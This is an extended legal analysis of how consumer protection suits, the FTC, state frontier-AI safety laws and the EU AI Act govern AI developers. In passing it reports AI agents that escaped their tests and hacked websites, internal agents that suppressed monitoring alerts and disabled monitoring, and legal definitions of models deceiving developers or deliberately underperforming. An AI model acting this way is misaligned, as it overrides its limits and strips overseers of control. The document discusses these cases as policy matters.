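State governments had already sued OpenAI under similar laws, but with almost the opposite complaint. Florida was the first, in June 2026. Its Department of Legal Affairs sued under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, accusing OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT and thereby helping mass shooters, encouraging suicides and getting children addicted. The state also wants the court to declare the marketing and sale of ChatGPT a public nuisance, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

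On 14 October, eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They modeled their suits on New Mexico's case against Meta, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In that case, a jury imposed $375 million in penalties because Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for children, though the state argued that Meta knew they were not. A judge later added $567 million. The eight states don't have to prove that ChatGPT has a design defect, only that OpenAI put a dangerous product on the market and lied about it.

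The nonprofits rely on the companies' public warnings about AI, while the states rely on OpenAI's reassurances. Such warnings are a defence to a deception claim because they disclose the risk, but in a nuisance case they show that the company knew about it. OpenAI's warnings could therefore help it in Arkansas and hurt it in San Francisco, although warnings about the end of the world do little to disclose what a chatbot might tell a depressed teenager.

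The states also want to control future models. Arkansas is asking for fines of $10,000 per violation, a halt to testing of OpenAI's most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that the safeguards work, and a ban on self-improving models until OpenAI can show that they will act in line with human values (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). Judges normally fit an injunction to the violation. If OpenAI's offence was to call ChatGPT safe, the obvious remedy is to order the company to stop saying so or to make the product safer. Arkansas tries to justify its broader demands by citing the agents that escaped their tests, but the link between those escapes and misled customers is weak.

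Florida made a similar request in September, asking its court to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. The judge had not decided by mid-November. After the request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards, according to Claims Journal. The company may have paused mainly because of what its own tests found rather than because of Florida's request, since it was also delaying the launch of its newest model over safety concerns that week, as Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) notes.

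### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the national consumer protection agency. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in almost every industry, so the FTC doesn't need a law about AI to investigate an AI company. NIST, by contrast, has the testers but no power to punish anyone.

Under the FTC's policy, a statement is **deceptive** if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead or that anyone was hurt.

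The test for an **unfair** practice is harder to meet. Congress wrote it into 15 U.S.C. 45(n) in 1994, and it has three parts:

1. The practice "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers".
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

Whether a small chance of enormous harm passes the first part of the test is an old dispute. In 1984 the FTC held that International Harvester, a tractor maker, had acted unfairly by not warning farmers that hot fuel could spray out of the tank, though this had injured very few people. In 2016 it applied the same idea to LabMD, a medical laboratory with poor data security, reasoning that a practice can be unfair if the possible injury is large, even when its probability is low. A federal appeals court doubted this, because something with a low likelihood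 is not "likely". Two years later the court threw out the FTC's order for a different reason: it required a reasonable security programme without saying what that involved, which made it too vague to enforce. An order to make frontier models "reasonably safe" would have both problems, the low probability of the harm and the vagueness of the requirement.

The third part of the test is also a problem for anyone who wants to stop frontier AI, because consumers like the product. In September 2026, a group of plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google under competition law over an alleged agreement to slow AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They claim that a coordinated slowdown harms paying subscribers.

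The FTC can gather evidence by ordering companies to file special reports under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, even if it does not suspect them of wrongdoing. If it does suspect a violation, it can issue a civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena that can require documents or testimony. If a company refuses, the FTC must go to court to enforce the demand.

Most cases end in a consent order, in which the company agrees to certain terms, usually without admitting anything. The order typically lasts 20 years. The FTC normally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5, but it can seek more than $50,000 for each later violation of an order. Facebook, now Meta, accepted an order about its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it. The FTC can also ask a federal court for an injunction if a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, so in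 principle it could try to stop a release.

### The Commission's AI cases

The FTC has mostly used these powers against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do.

| Year | Subject | Theory | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Complaint about OpenAI's GPT-4 | Deception and unfairness | Demand for records, no announced case |
| 2023 | Rite Aid's facial recognition, which wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves | Unfairness | Five-year ban on using the technology |
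| 2024 | DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" | Deception | Order and $193,000 payment |
| 2024 | Evolv's AI weapon scanners, sold to schools | Deception | Order, with some schools free to cancel contracts |
| 2024 | Rytr's generator of product reviews | Helping customers deceive others | Order, which the FTC cancelled in 2025 |
| 2025 | Workado's detector of AI-written text | Deception | Order to have evidence for its accuracy claims |
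| 2025 | Companion chatbots from seven companies | Section 6(b) study | Reports to the FTC, no penalties |
| 2026 | Safety at OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Deception and unfairness | Investigation continuing |

The first case in the table most resembles the nonprofits' suit. In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, asked the FTC to stop OpenAI from releasing further commercial versions of GPT-4, which it called biased, deceptive and a risk to public safety. That July the FTC sent OpenAI a long demand for records, including questions about false statements ChatGPT had made about real people. By the time the FTC opened a wider investigation in 2026, it had announced no case against OpenAI, and OpenAI had released many more models.

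The Workado case is more typical. The company advertised its detector as 98% accurate, and the FTC found that it was right only 53% of the time on general text. This kind of case suits the FTC because the claim is precise and anyone can check it.

The Rytr case shows how the FTC's current leadership thinks about misuse. Rytr sold a writing tool that could produce detailed product reviews, which a customer could post as if a real buyer had written them. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented from the FTC's 2024 action against the company, objecting to treating a general tool as illegal because some people might use it to deceive. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC cancelled the order. By Ferguson's reasoning, it would be hard to call a frontier model unfair just because a criminal could use it to hack a hospital.

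The FTC's 2025 study of companion chatbots covered Alphabet, Character.AI's developer, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked the companies how they test for harm to children and what they tell users and parents about the risks. The Consumer Federation of America and others had already complained to the FTC and all 50 state attorneys general that chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio posed as licensed therapists and invented licence numbers.

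The FTC's investigation began in the summer of 2026, and the agency confirmed it on 30 September. A senior official called it industry-wide, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic was pitching its stock market flotation to investors that day, and had told them that the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

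A company can lose a lot from an investigation like this before the FTC proves anything. The White House also has an interest in the investigation, since Ferguson co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI. In October the task force announced that AI companies must report and fix safety incidents immediately. The FTC is useful to the task force because it can make legally enforceable demands.

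### How a broken promise becomes deception

Suppose a developer called Larkfield sells a chatbot subscription. Its website has a safety policy that reads: "We will not release a model capable of serious cyberattacks until an outside laboratory confirms that its safeguards work." The subscription page links to the policy. Larkfield's tests then show that its new model can carry out serious cyberattacks. The outside laboratory needs six weeks, but a competitor is about to launch, so Larkfield releases the model after two weeks and leaves the policy on its website.

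The FTC would work through the case roughly as follows:

1. **Did the company make a claim?** Yes, and a precise one. If Larkfield had written only that it was "committed to safety", the FTC would have struggled to show that the statement was false.
2. **Would the claim mislead a reasonable customer?** Anyone who subscribed after the release would have assumed that the laboratory had approved the model. It had not.
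3. **Was the claim material?** The FTC presumes that express claims are. Larkfield could try to show that hardly anyone reads safety policies, which is probably true. But the FTC would look for customers who did, such as a clinic that chose Larkfield because of the policy.
4. **Did anyone get hurt?** It doesn't matter. The model may never have helped with a cyberattack, and its safeguards may even be excellent.

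Larkfield would probably sign a consent order that forbids it to misrepresent its safety testing and makes it pay for regular outside assessments. The FTC could fine it only if it broke the order, but a state attorney general could seek penalties immediately. If a court counted each of 20,000 subscribers as a violation and imposed the $10,000 per violation that Arkansas is seeking from OpenAI, the penalty would be $200 million.

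But Larkfield could have avoided most of this by deleting the promise from its website the day before the release, since new subscribers would then have seen nothing false. Existing subscribers would have a stronger complaint, because in 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning for changing its privacy policy and applying the new terms to data it had already collected. If Larkfield had never made the promise, it would have deceived nobody. Deception law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less, or to write "we aim to" instead of "we will". State laws that require large developers to publish safety frameworks remove some of that incentive.

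A real promise of this kind may already exist. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that leading technology executives signed a self-regulatory accord on AI at the White House the day before the FTC confirmed its investigation. If a company advertised its signature to customers and then ignored the terms, the FTC could treat the accord much as it would treat Larkfield's policy, provided the terms were specific enough to establish a violation.

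### Fines in Britain and compensation in the EU

Larkfield would face a quicker penalty in Britain. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to decide, without first going to court, that a company has broken consumer law. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 it can order compensation and fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, even for a first offence. The company could then appeal to a court.

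The CMA would have to show that the false promise was likely to make an average consumer take a "transactional decision", such as subscribing, that they would not otherwise have taken. The CMA can impose a larger fine than the FTC, but it protects a narrower group of people. British law defines a consumer as an individual acting mainly outside their business, so the clinic that relied on Larkfield's policy would not count, whereas the FTC often protects small businesses.

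EU product liability law, by contrast, aims to compensate people injured by products. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Liability is strict, so victims must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may reasonably expect or that the law requires.

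Victims do not need to have bought anything to sue. If a criminal used a model to shut down a hospital, an injured patient could in principle sue the model's developer. The criminal's involvement would not reduce the developer's liability if a defect in the model had also contributed. Proving the defect would be difficult, because a model that helps with a cyberattack may have worked as its developer designed it. The patient would probably have to argue that the model's safeguards were much weaker than people could expect. The directive helps by letting a court order the developer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the developer refuses.

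The hospital itself could not claim under the directive, which compensates only individuals, for injury, damaged property and lost personal data. A developer has a defence if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the member state has removed that defence. Developers will presumably use this defence often, since nobody fully understands how frontier models work. They have another defence if they never put the product on the market, which could protect a company whose unreleased model escaped during a test.

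### What counts as evidence, and whose harm counts

A consumer protection case rarely requires testing a model. A capability evaluation or safeguard test matters mainly when it shows that a company knew something different from what it told the public. If Larkfield had published test results showing that its model was dangerous, those results would have protected it against a charge of deception. This is why the FTC asked for marketing material as well as incident reports. The agency also plans to seek information from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). METR's records could show what a developer knew before a release.

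This makes consumer protection law a poor fit for the theft of a model's weights. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of Mythos 5, the product would still work as before for Anthropic's customers. The FTC has brought many cases about poor data security, but they mostly concern customers' personal information. It could call weak protection of the weights unfair, but it would have to show that consumers were likely to be injured, which would depend on what the thieves did later. The case would be simpler if the company had falsely advertised its security.

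Consumer protection law gives some protection to people who never bought the product. In 2021 the FTC banned SpyFone from the surveillance business because its app let buyers secretly monitor other people's phones, and the victims were the people being monitored. But secret monitoring was what SpyFone sold, whereas a frontier model has millions of harmless uses, which the unfairness test requires the FTC to count in the developer's favour.

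The escaped agents are even harder to fit into a consumer protection case. According to Curi, the current investigation follows incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites. An unreleased model has no customers, and most of the victims were institutions, such as a university library and a health department. To bring a consumer case, the FTC would have to find people whose personal data the agents exposed, or customers who subscribed to a released product because the company said it had its models under control.

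## The state laws on catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois

The people suing OpenAI have to argue that escaped agents and future disasters fall under laws written mainly to stop dishonest selling. Three states have passed laws specifically about frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as do the first parts of Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). All three laws require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents, but none lets officials stop a release.

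New York and Illinois copied most of California's wording. New York's legislature had first passed a stricter bill, with fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December 2025, after the legislature had agreed to rewrite it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version, with fines a tenth as large, in March 2026.

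### Which developers the laws cover

In all three states, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the interim threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order. The count includes later rounds of training, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model into a much better one. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a frontier model, even if it never sells the model.

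To count as a "large frontier developer," a company and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers have most of the duties. A smaller company has to publish a short report when it releases a frontier model, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and report serious incidents. But the penalty clauses in all three laws mention only large developers, so a smaller company that hid an incident would break the law without risking a fine under it.

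Distillation weakens this threshold because it may let a company reproduce much of a stronger model's ability with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but it cannot change them itself.

### How the laws define a catastrophe

The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. (An earlier draft required more than 100 deaths, according to a California State Assembly analysis.) The incident must also involve a model doing at least one of these things:

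- giving expert-level help to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight", or doing something unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The other two states use the same definition. It covers biological weapons, which Trump's cybersecurity order leaves out, and lists loss of control as a separate danger. Its treatment of hacking is almost the reverse of the order's. An attack on a hospital that killed more than 50 patients would count if a model acted on its own, but probably not if a criminal directed the model step by step, because a human would be supervising it.

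The definition also excludes information that the public can get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, Anthropic's best argument was that rival models could find the same software flaws. Under the state laws, that argument would not help because the rivals are also foundation models, but pointing to a textbook with the same information would.

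Lawful activity of the federal government is also exempt, so a lawful military operation that used Claude would fall outside these laws however many people it killed. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The harm must also come from a single incident, so a chatbot that endangered thousands of teenagers in separate incidents would not qualify. States are left to address that problem through consumer protection suits.

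### What developers must publish

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework covers ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what protections it then adds, how it secures the weights of unreleased models, and how it handles the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. The duty to cover internal use fills a gap in the federal scheme, under which officials are invited to look at a model only when it is nearly ready for release.

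On each topic, though, the company only has to describe its own approach. It chooses the capability evaluations and the scores that count as dangerous. It does not have to run any particular safeguard test, or any propensity evaluation at all, even though loss of control is one of the risks the law names. The Assembly's analysis of the earlier draft acknowledged that the bill set no particular standards. The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly more demanding, since a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each topic.

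A reasonable argument for this approach is that tests of frontier models go out of date quickly, so any test written into a statute would soon be obsolete. But the approach also lets a developer choose a threshold that its models are unlikely to reach. The laws therefore mainly make companies keep promises that most were already making voluntarily, as California's legislature acknowledged in the text of SB 53.

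This would have made things harder for Larkfield, the imaginary company that could avoid most of its legal trouble by deleting a safety promise from its website. If Larkfield were a large developer, it would have to keep a framework on its website, and ignoring that framework would break the law whether or not any customer had read it. Larkfield could still rewrite the framework to promise less, as long as it published the new version with a justification within 30 days.

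When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can do this in the system card that most companies already publish. About every three months, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The public does not see these summaries.

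### Incident reports

The three laws share a definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four situations:

1. Someone gets access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer or user loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

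A developer has to report only after harm has occurred, except in cases of deception. California legislators added this limit when they narrowed the bill, according to a later State Assembly analysis. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of Mythos 5, Anthropic would not have to report the theft under any of these laws unless somebody got hurt, and by then the report would be much less useful.

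Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. California's period starts when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, it starts once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't wait until its investigation ends to start counting the 72 hours. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

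A three-day reporting deadline seems better than a fifteen-day one. The earlier report will contain more mistakes, but developers can correct them later, and officials may still be able to limit the damage.

The incident reports are exempt from public records laws, and the public gets only an annual summary without company names. Secrecy may make developers more candid and keeps details of security flaws from attackers. But outsiders can't check whether a company reported an incident that later became public.

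### Whistleblowers

Officials cannot easily see inside a company, so they depend partly on its employees for information. California and Illinois prohibit a frontier developer from punishing a "covered employee" who reports a serious danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain managers. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the employee monthly updates, and share the reports with directors every quarter. California's SB 53 already requires the same channel as Illinois, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the Illinois channel as an advance on California's approach. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

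A covered employee is someone whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that a model had switched off its monitoring would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, California also lets covered employees sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees.

### The agencies that receive the reports

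| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
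| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Annual from 2028 |

California's Office of Emergency Services coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires. The office is good at receiving urgent reports and alerting the right people, and it could do this for an AI incident without knowing much about AI. How it would use a quarterly summary of the risk that a developer's internal model might evade oversight is less clear. SB 53 requires the office to review incident reports but gives it no power to inspect a company or test a model.

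New York chose its financial regulator, which supervises banks and insurers and already requires them to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. The regulator's staff have experience supervising large companies but not evaluating AI models. Its new office can write rules and add reporting requirements, and large developers pay its costs, so it should be able to hire specialists. Of the three bodies, it is the most likely to become a real supervisor.

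New York also comes closest to requiring a licence. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. But the statement mostly covers the company's addresses, owners and contacts, and the law gives no grounds for rejecting a statement because a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Illinois has a similar rule.

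Like California, Illinois gave the work to its emergency management agency, but it requires developers to pay outsiders for the missing expertise. From 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to have access to people with technical knowledge of frontier model safety, and to see unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay until 2028 gives the safety community time to develop auditing skills that hardly exist yet.

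The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's framework section, not whether its models are safe. If a company set a careless threshold and followed it, the auditor would probably have to find it compliant. The company also chooses its auditor, who may hope to be hired again. Even so, the audit is the only provision in the three laws that requires an outsider to check a company's claims about itself. No state official can test a model, though the EU has given its AI Office that power.

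In all three states, only the Attorney General can sue for the main fines, which are small. The maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

### Enforcement so far

Of the three laws, only California's has been in effect long enough to be enforced. In August 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

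California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes claims of public nuisance and deceptive promises about safety, and does not mention SB 53. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

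Bonta had good reason to use the older laws. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them, but the penalty section of SB 53 provides only for fines of up to $1 million per violation. An intrusion that injured nobody also may not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. The law's clause about deceptive models might cover another of his allegations, which cites OpenAI's own report in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If OpenAI notified the Office of Emergency Services about this, that notice is confidential.

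SB 53 can still matter in suits under older laws because it preserves other legal remedies and, unlike the New York and Illinois laws, does not expressly bar private suits. A plaintiff might argue that a developer who violates SB 53 has also committed an "unlawful" business practice under California's Unfair Competition Law. The nonprofits that want to halt frontier development could try this argument, although a breach of a disclosure law would hardly justify a complete halt.

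Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Bonta's case partly supports that prediction. OpenAI announced the hack itself, and much of what he cites against the company comes from its own publications, so a developer that kept quiet would be harder to catch.

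### The federal attempt to override state laws

Congress can override ("pre-empt") state law, but a president cannot do so alone. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision meant to block state AI laws for ten years, and by November Republicans in Congress were trying again (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

In December 2025 President Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening states with the loss of federal broadband money. Without a federal AI statute, the most obvious legal basis for those lawsuits is that a state is interfering with interstate commerce. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law restricting the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though most of the farms were in other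 states. The funding threat may also be vulnerable, because Congress had already approved the money. Neither threat stopped Hochul or Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois, who signed SB 315 in July 2026.

Several bills would give the override a firmer basis. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, published a draft that would block state laws on AI development for three years. It would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labor unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed the draft, and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would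 let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

The case for overriding state laws starts from the fact that a frontier model is the same product everywhere. A developer cannot easily follow one safety framework in New York and another in Texas, so the strictest state ends up setting the rule for people in other states, who cannot vote for its legislators. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, calls the RAISE Act another "unique state standard" even though it borrows from California's law. Fifty state emergency offices would also have to compete for the few people who understand these systems, and the best government testers already work for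 CAISI.

So far, however, the differences between states are small. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law generally tracks the other two, and a developer could comply with all three by writing one detailed framework, reporting within 72 hours and hiring an auditor. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald, which suggests they did not find it very burdensome. All three laws also let developers meet the incident reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard that officials have recognised. Illinois requires that standard to include independent audits as well.

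The state laws therefore make room for federal rules, and the dispute is mainly about what Congress would replace them with. The June draft would require more frequent audits than Illinois does, and the Senate draft would create a power to block models, which no state has. If Congress passed either draft with a competent agency to enforce it, people worried about catastrophic risk would lose little when it overrode the state laws. They would lose much more if Congress froze the state laws and then weakened the federal duties, because the existing federal scheme is voluntary and does not require companies to report incidents. By early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of these proposals, and developers were preparing for the New York and Illinois laws to take effect on 1 January.

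## The EU AI Act and the AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models. Unlike any American state official, it can test frontier models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, examine their models, fine them and, in an extreme case, take a model off the European market. These powers come from a product safety law, so they apply only if a company supplies its model in Europe. Claude Mythos was a difficult first case because only chosen partners could use it.

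### Models as goods in a single market

The EU regulates toys, lifts and medical devices by setting safety requirements for the whole Union and letting any product that meets them circulate freely. The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies this method to AI, so a developer faces one set of rules instead of 27 national ones. The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most of the AI systems that companies build with those models. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, calls this a hybrid arrangement.

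The EU had tried the alternative with its data protection law, which each country's regulator enforces separately. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that this fragmentation slowed enforcement, and that critics have accused some of the regulators of being inconsistent and under-resourced.

The AI Act is a product law, and it treats a model as a product from its "placing on the market", the first time a provider supplies it in the EU for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. Supplying it free of charge, or to a single customer, is enough. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer is still using only for research or prototyping.

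If Larkfield, the imaginary developer, trains a powerful model in Texas and only its own engineers use it, the Act probably does not apply. If Larkfield then sells access to one architect in Lisbon, the Act does apply. But under one of the Act's recitals, even internal use can count as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product the company provides to others or if it affects people's rights. If the internal model wrote most of the code for a chatbot that Larkfield sells in Europe, lawyers could dispute whether it was essential.

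### Which models carry extra duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" have further duties.

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it, but can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

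The Commission can also put a model below the threshold into the category, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of 60 independent experts. It can consider factors such as benchmark results and the number of business users. California's definition has no such provision. A model trained with little compute on a stronger model's answers could therefore fall outside SB 53 but still be placed in the EU category.

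The Act defines systemic risk loosely, with no numerical threshold such as 50 victims or a billion dollars of damage. The risk must come from a model's high-impact capabilities, have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread through the products that depend on the model. The effect can come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

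Article 55 gives providers of these models four duties:

1. to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
2. to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from its development, its placing on the market or its use
3. to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
4. to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure

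The word "development" in the second duty is in tension with the exemption for work done before release. The Commission could use it to argue that a company already selling a model in Europe must also have managed the risks of building it. The fourth duty is firmer than anything in the state laws, which let a developer write its own security plan and then require the developer to follow it. But "adequate" is a vague standard, and a company could not tell from Article 55 alone which tests to run or how much effort is required.

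### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, details how companies can comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company that refused to sign. The Commission has said it will place more trust in signatories, while others can expect more requests for information.

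The Code's safety and security chapter names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.** A model might make an attack or accident easier or more destructive.
- **Loss of control.** People might lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably.
- **Cyber offence.** A model might enable large and sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems.
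- **Harmful manipulation.** Someone might use a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of many people, or of a few people with important decisions to make.

Signatories must also look for other risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* includes threats to fundamental rights among these risks.

For each risk, the company must evaluate the model, which may require capability evaluations, propensity evaluations and safeguard tests. None of the American schemes includes that combination. Testers must try to draw out the abilities a determined attacker could reach and allow for the possibility that the model is deliberately underperforming. The Code suggests giving them at least 20 working days for most evaluations, and they may need a version of the model with few or no safeguards. Independent outsiders must also test the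 model, unless it is as safe as one that has already passed or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

After the tests, the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote in its own safety framework. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that this leaves the Office blind to an important kind of evidence, because developers do not have to disclose as decisions how they define "safe", which test they find conclusive or when they stop testing. "Blind" seems too strong, since a signatory must send the Office its framework and a report on each model, with reasons for accepting the risk. Her stronger point is that each developer uses its own definitions, so officials struggle to compare one company's "acceptable" with another's. She proposes a public taxonomy of these choices.

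The public may see only summaries of the frameworks and reports, so European citizens may learn less than Californians, even though the European regulator learns more than California's.

The Code also gives companies two days to report a model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Unlike the American state laws, the five-day rule covers the theft of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt.

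### What the Commission can do to a developer

Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later.

| Article | Power | Main condition | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
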